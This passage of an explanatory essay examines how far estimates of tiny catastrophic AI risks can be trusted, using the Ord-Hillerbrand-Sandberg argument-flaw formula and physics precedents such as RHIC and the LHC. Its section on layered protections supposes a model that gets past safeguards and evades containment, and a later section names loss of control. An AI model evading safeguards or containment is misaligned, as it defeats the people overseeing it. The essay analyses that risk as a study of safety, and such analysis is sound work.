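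Releases made at the same time can differ too. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a study of AI-enabled terrorism, expects that a very large attack would involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. If only 30 of the 300 harmless releases were of those kinds, the bound for the next such release is about 10%, however safe the other 270 were.

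### When the argument may be wrong

Developers can try to get below these bounds by giving reasons why a disaster is unlikely. Such an argument can produce any number, however small, but the number is only as reliable as the argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula in which *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound:

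$$P(X) = P(X\mid A)\,P(A) + P(X\mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

A safety report estimates only $P(X\mid A)$, the risk if its own reasoning is correct. Suppose it puts that risk at one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a 5% risk of catastrophe if it is, then

$$P(X) = 0.000001 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0005$$

or about one in 2,000, which is 500 times the reported risk. If the report had claimed one in a billion instead, the answer would still be about one in 2,000, because nearly all the risk comes from the possible flaw.

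*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* makes the same point with an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Staff at a website publishing the forecast would accidentally swap the two candidates' figures more often than once in a billion times, so a reader should be less confident of the incumbent's victory than the model's figure implies.

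The table shows the lowest overall risk that someone can claim, even if the argument itself puts the risk at zero.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | 1% risk if flawed | 5% risk if flawed | 20% risk if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 50 |

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often arguments are flawed. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The true error rate is higher because many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though such mistakes can kill. A sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results, though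 most of the errors were small.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, in which one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If the theory, model and calculations each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the argument has about a 3% chance of failing.

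If a report gives a risk of 30%, a mistake in it could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But when the reported risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be lower by at most one in a billion, and it can be higher by far more.

The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal warns against assuming that ignorance justifies a figure like 5%. He imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and, out of humility, gives a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000. People are also bad at telling small probabilities apart. College graduates in a Forecasting Research Institute survey gave a median 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. When the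 institute showed people from the same sample examples of rare events and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was one in 30 million.

A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. METR thought Anthropic's original evidence about automated research was inadequate, but agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. Most mistakes in a safety report don't make the product more dangerous. But a developer who relies on this has to argue that the danger would still be small if the main argument failed, and that second argument could also be wrong.

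Ord and colleagues accept that their own method might be wrong, but calculate that this would matter less than one might expect. In one of their examples, allowing for a possible flaw in a risk assessment raises the estimated risk from one in a billion to one in a million. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues' method is mistaken should still put the risk at about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

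They also reply to the worry that their method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Nobody knows of a way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel out. AI is different because people have described ways it could cause a catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny.

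### How physicists examined the end of the world

Physicists have had to decide several times whether an experiment might destroy the Earth. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* reports that, just before the first nuclear test in 1945, Enrico Fermi invited his colleagues to bet on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Hans Bethe had already calculated that such a fire was almost certainly impossible.

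In 1946 Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a report for the Los Alamos laboratory. The danger was that the heat of a nuclear explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to make more of them fuse. The three physicists made assumptions that exaggerated the danger and still found that the hot air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, but they recommended further work.

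Eight years later, Los Alamos scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT, but it released 15 million. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. As Ord and colleagues explain, the designers understood the theory, but their model left out reactions in the fuel's lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake. The team was expert, the science was well developed and everyone knew the stakes were high, so it would be hard to claim that arguments in a much younger field fail less than one time in a thousand.

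In 1999 another group of physicists reviewed the disasters people feared from RHIC, a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. One was that a collision might create *strange matter*, a hypothetical substance that could turn ordinary matter it touched into more strange matter until it had converted the whole planet. Theory was little help, because models of strange matter differed on whether it would be stable and what charge it would have.

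The Moon and the stars have survived billions of years of collisions with cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space that often have far more energy than any collider can produce. These collisions gave physicists, in effect, an enormous number of harmless trials of the planned collider experiment.

The trials differed slightly from the experiment, however. Strange matter from a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving very fast and might pass straight through, whereas two beams colliding head-on could leave some almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays colliding with each other in open space. Any strange matter from these collisions would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields, eventually become part of new stars, and destroy them. The team used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to calculate that the risk from RHIC was below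 two in a billion per year. By the rule of three, the collider would have to run harmlessly for 1.5 billion years to provide the same bound on its own.

This calculation took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Even if the risk given a flawed argument were only one in a thousand, the total risk would be three in a million, or 1,500 times the stated bound.

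In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument. The argument treated the Earth's survival as ordinary evidence and ignored the anthropic shadow, the bias that arises because nobody is left to record a disaster that kills everyone. Suppose many planets are each hit on average four times by a type of disaster that kills everyone on the planet half the time. People on the surviving planets will find, on average, only two such disasters in their records, and will think these disasters are half as common as they really are. If the disaster kills everyone nine times out of ten, the true rate is ten times the recorded one. This bias is one reason failed predictions of doom are weak evidence about extinction, though AI's record is too short to support a low upper bound on the risk even without this bias.

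Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the bias using the Earth's age. If planets were often destroyed, most surviving observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their new bound was less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the old one, so finding a flaw doesn't always raise the estimate. The new bound depends on a complicated model of how often planets form, which could also be wrong.

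In 2008 Giddings and Mangano examined whether the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) could make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They gave three arguments, so that one could hold if another failed:

1. Several theories predict that such a black hole would evaporate almost immediately.
2. If it didn't evaporate, it would probably have an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made charged black holes too, and the Earth would have stopped them and been destroyed long ago.
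3. If it was both stable and uncharged, it would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or cosmic rays would have made similar ones that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, very dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If three arguments each had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were independent, all three would fail only once in a million times. But if there was also a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake that undermined all of them, the chance of all three failing would rise to about one in a thousand. Titotal gives a political example of how multiplying steps can mislead. In 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won the nomination, and titotal thinks the most likely mistake was treating the stages as independent,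 when a candidate who gets through one is more likely to get through the next.

Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability of disaster from the LHC. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano later spoke of less than 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument can justify so small a number, since the chance of a mistake in the argument is vastly greater. Ord and colleagues thought the LHC needed more analysis before it started. They calculated that if the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15% to keep expected deaths below 1,000. They saw no good reason to assume that it was. Their standard seems too strict here, because Giddings and Mangano had already given reasons why the Earth would be safe even if their first argument failed.

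### What AI has instead of cosmic rays

Cosmic rays are such good evidence that colliders are safe because their collisions far outnumber a collider's and often have more energy. There is no comparable record of harmless natural trials for advanced AI. The closest natural precedent is the arrival of humans, which went badly for many other large animals. AI developers can point to their past releases, but those systems are weaker than future ones and have done less work than future ones will.

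Developers can partly make up for this by making their tests harsher than ordinary use, for example by removing a model's safeguards or giving it a chance to misbehave. If a model didn't misbehave in any of a thousand such tests, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3% on its rate of misbehavior. That bound is useful for a product that handles a few risky tasks. But if the model faced a million similar situations in real use, the bound would allow 3,000 cases of misbehavior. The bound also holds only if the model behaves in real use as it does in tests.

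Developers can also use several layers of protection, as Giddings and Mangano used several arguments. A company might argue that its model can't carry out a dangerous plan, that its safeguards would block an attempt, and that people would contain the damage if the safeguards failed. If each claim had a 5% chance of being wrong and the three were independent, the chance of all three being wrong would be 1 in 8,000. They are probably not independent, because a model that is more capable than its developer thinks is also more likely to get past safeguards and evade containment. If safeguards and containment each had a 50% chance of failing against such a model, the chance of all three claims being wrong would be 1.25%, a hundred times higher.

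Applying the earlier table to AI requires an estimate of how likely the argument is to be flawed. The growth of time horizons fell outside METR's 95% interval within a year, and developers have had to move some models from "below the threshold" to "cannot rule it out" between one release and the next. On that record, 10% is a more reasonable estimate than 0.1%. If the risk of catastrophe is 5% when the argument is flawed, the lowest overall risk anyone could claim is 10% of 5%, or one in 200. A careful argument could therefore support a claim that the risk is below 1% for a period in which both estimates hold. A claim of one in 10,000 would require either much more reliable arguments or a good independent reason to think the risk would be very small even if the argument were flawed.

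Supporting a very small probability would likely take independent checks. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations and try to reach the same result with different models. They also suggest that one team try to assess the risk objectively while a second, as devil's advocate, tries to show a danger, and that each team criticise the other's work. METR already does some of this when it reviews Anthropic's risk reports, though it has to rely on what the company shows it.

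### From small losses to large ones

Insurers often estimate rare disasters from smaller, more frequent ones. Titotal tries this with terrorism, using data on more than 13,000 attacks over about 50 years. Their sizes follow a *power law*, in which the chance that an attack kills at least *x* people is

$$P(\text{at least } x \text{ deaths}) = C x^{-a}$$

where *C* and *a* are constants. Each tenfold increase in deaths divides the probability by the same factor, $10^a$. Extending the line to the whole human population gives a three-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years.

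Titotal advises readers not to take this number very seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation adds another seven. A slight downward bend in the line would make the answer at least a thousand times smaller. The exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and over seven orders of magnitude that difference changes the result by a factor of about 30 billion.

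Fitting the line would be even harder for AI than for terrorism, because AI has caused far fewer deaths. Titotal expects the result would be a very low probability of extinction, but it would describe current AI, and people are mainly worried about future systems.

Experts do not seem to place AI catastrophe on such a line. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance. The same panel gave a 1% to 5% chance, depending on how fast AI progresses by 2030, that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. The death threshold is seven orders of magnitude higher in the second question, but the probability is only 12 to 62 times lower. Each tenfold increase in deaths therefore cuts the probability by less than half, compared with at least two thirds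 in the terrorism data. The comparison is rough because an event can meet the lower threshold through financial damage alone. But it suggests that the experts expect the worst disasters to have different causes from smaller ones, such as loss of control, which a count of accidents and cyberattacks would miss.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun asking AI models for such estimates. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project that Tim Harford wrote about, which takes the median of four leading models' forecasts for harms of many sizes. In September, the median forecast was a 0.01% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a year, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Harford later gave the 2050 figure as below 5%, perhaps because the project updates its forecasts weekly. The individual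 models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

Harford thinks we might learn something about larger losses from smaller ones, which we can observe. AIRO makes this easier to check because the same models forecast both. But an event can reach one of AIRO's severity levels by causing either 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. A cyberattack that cost $220 billion and killed nobody would confirm a forecast at that level but wouldn't show much about whether AI could kill a billion people.

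The models' good results on other questions don't show that their smallest probabilities are right. Checking the 0.01% forecast by the rule of three would take 30,000 similar forecasts without a single catastrophe. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) relies on such questions to estimate how much the risk would rise if AI progressed faster. AIRO also explains that the models search the web before they answer, so they may find and copy human estimates. Agreement with human experts is therefore not necessarily independent confirmation.

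Small losses are more useful for testing the reasoning behind an estimate. Ord and colleagues suggest that anyone who estimates the chance of a huge disaster should also say how often smaller ones will happen, so that others can compare the prediction with events. The institute's experts gave a 62% chance that the first major AI harm will come by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that, if it does, it will come by 2031. Together these give about a 16% chance by 2031. A sceptic might give it 2%. A major harm by 2031 would favour the experts by about eight to one, but the absence of one would favour the sceptic by only 98 to 84, so several years without a major harm would hardly change the odds between them.

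The event would be much weaker evidence about extinction. The forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and either could happen without an AI system trying to take control. Some also expected an early disaster to persuade governments to impose protective rules. If they are right, a disaster could show that the sceptic had underestimated AI's dangers while also making a much larger disaster less likely.
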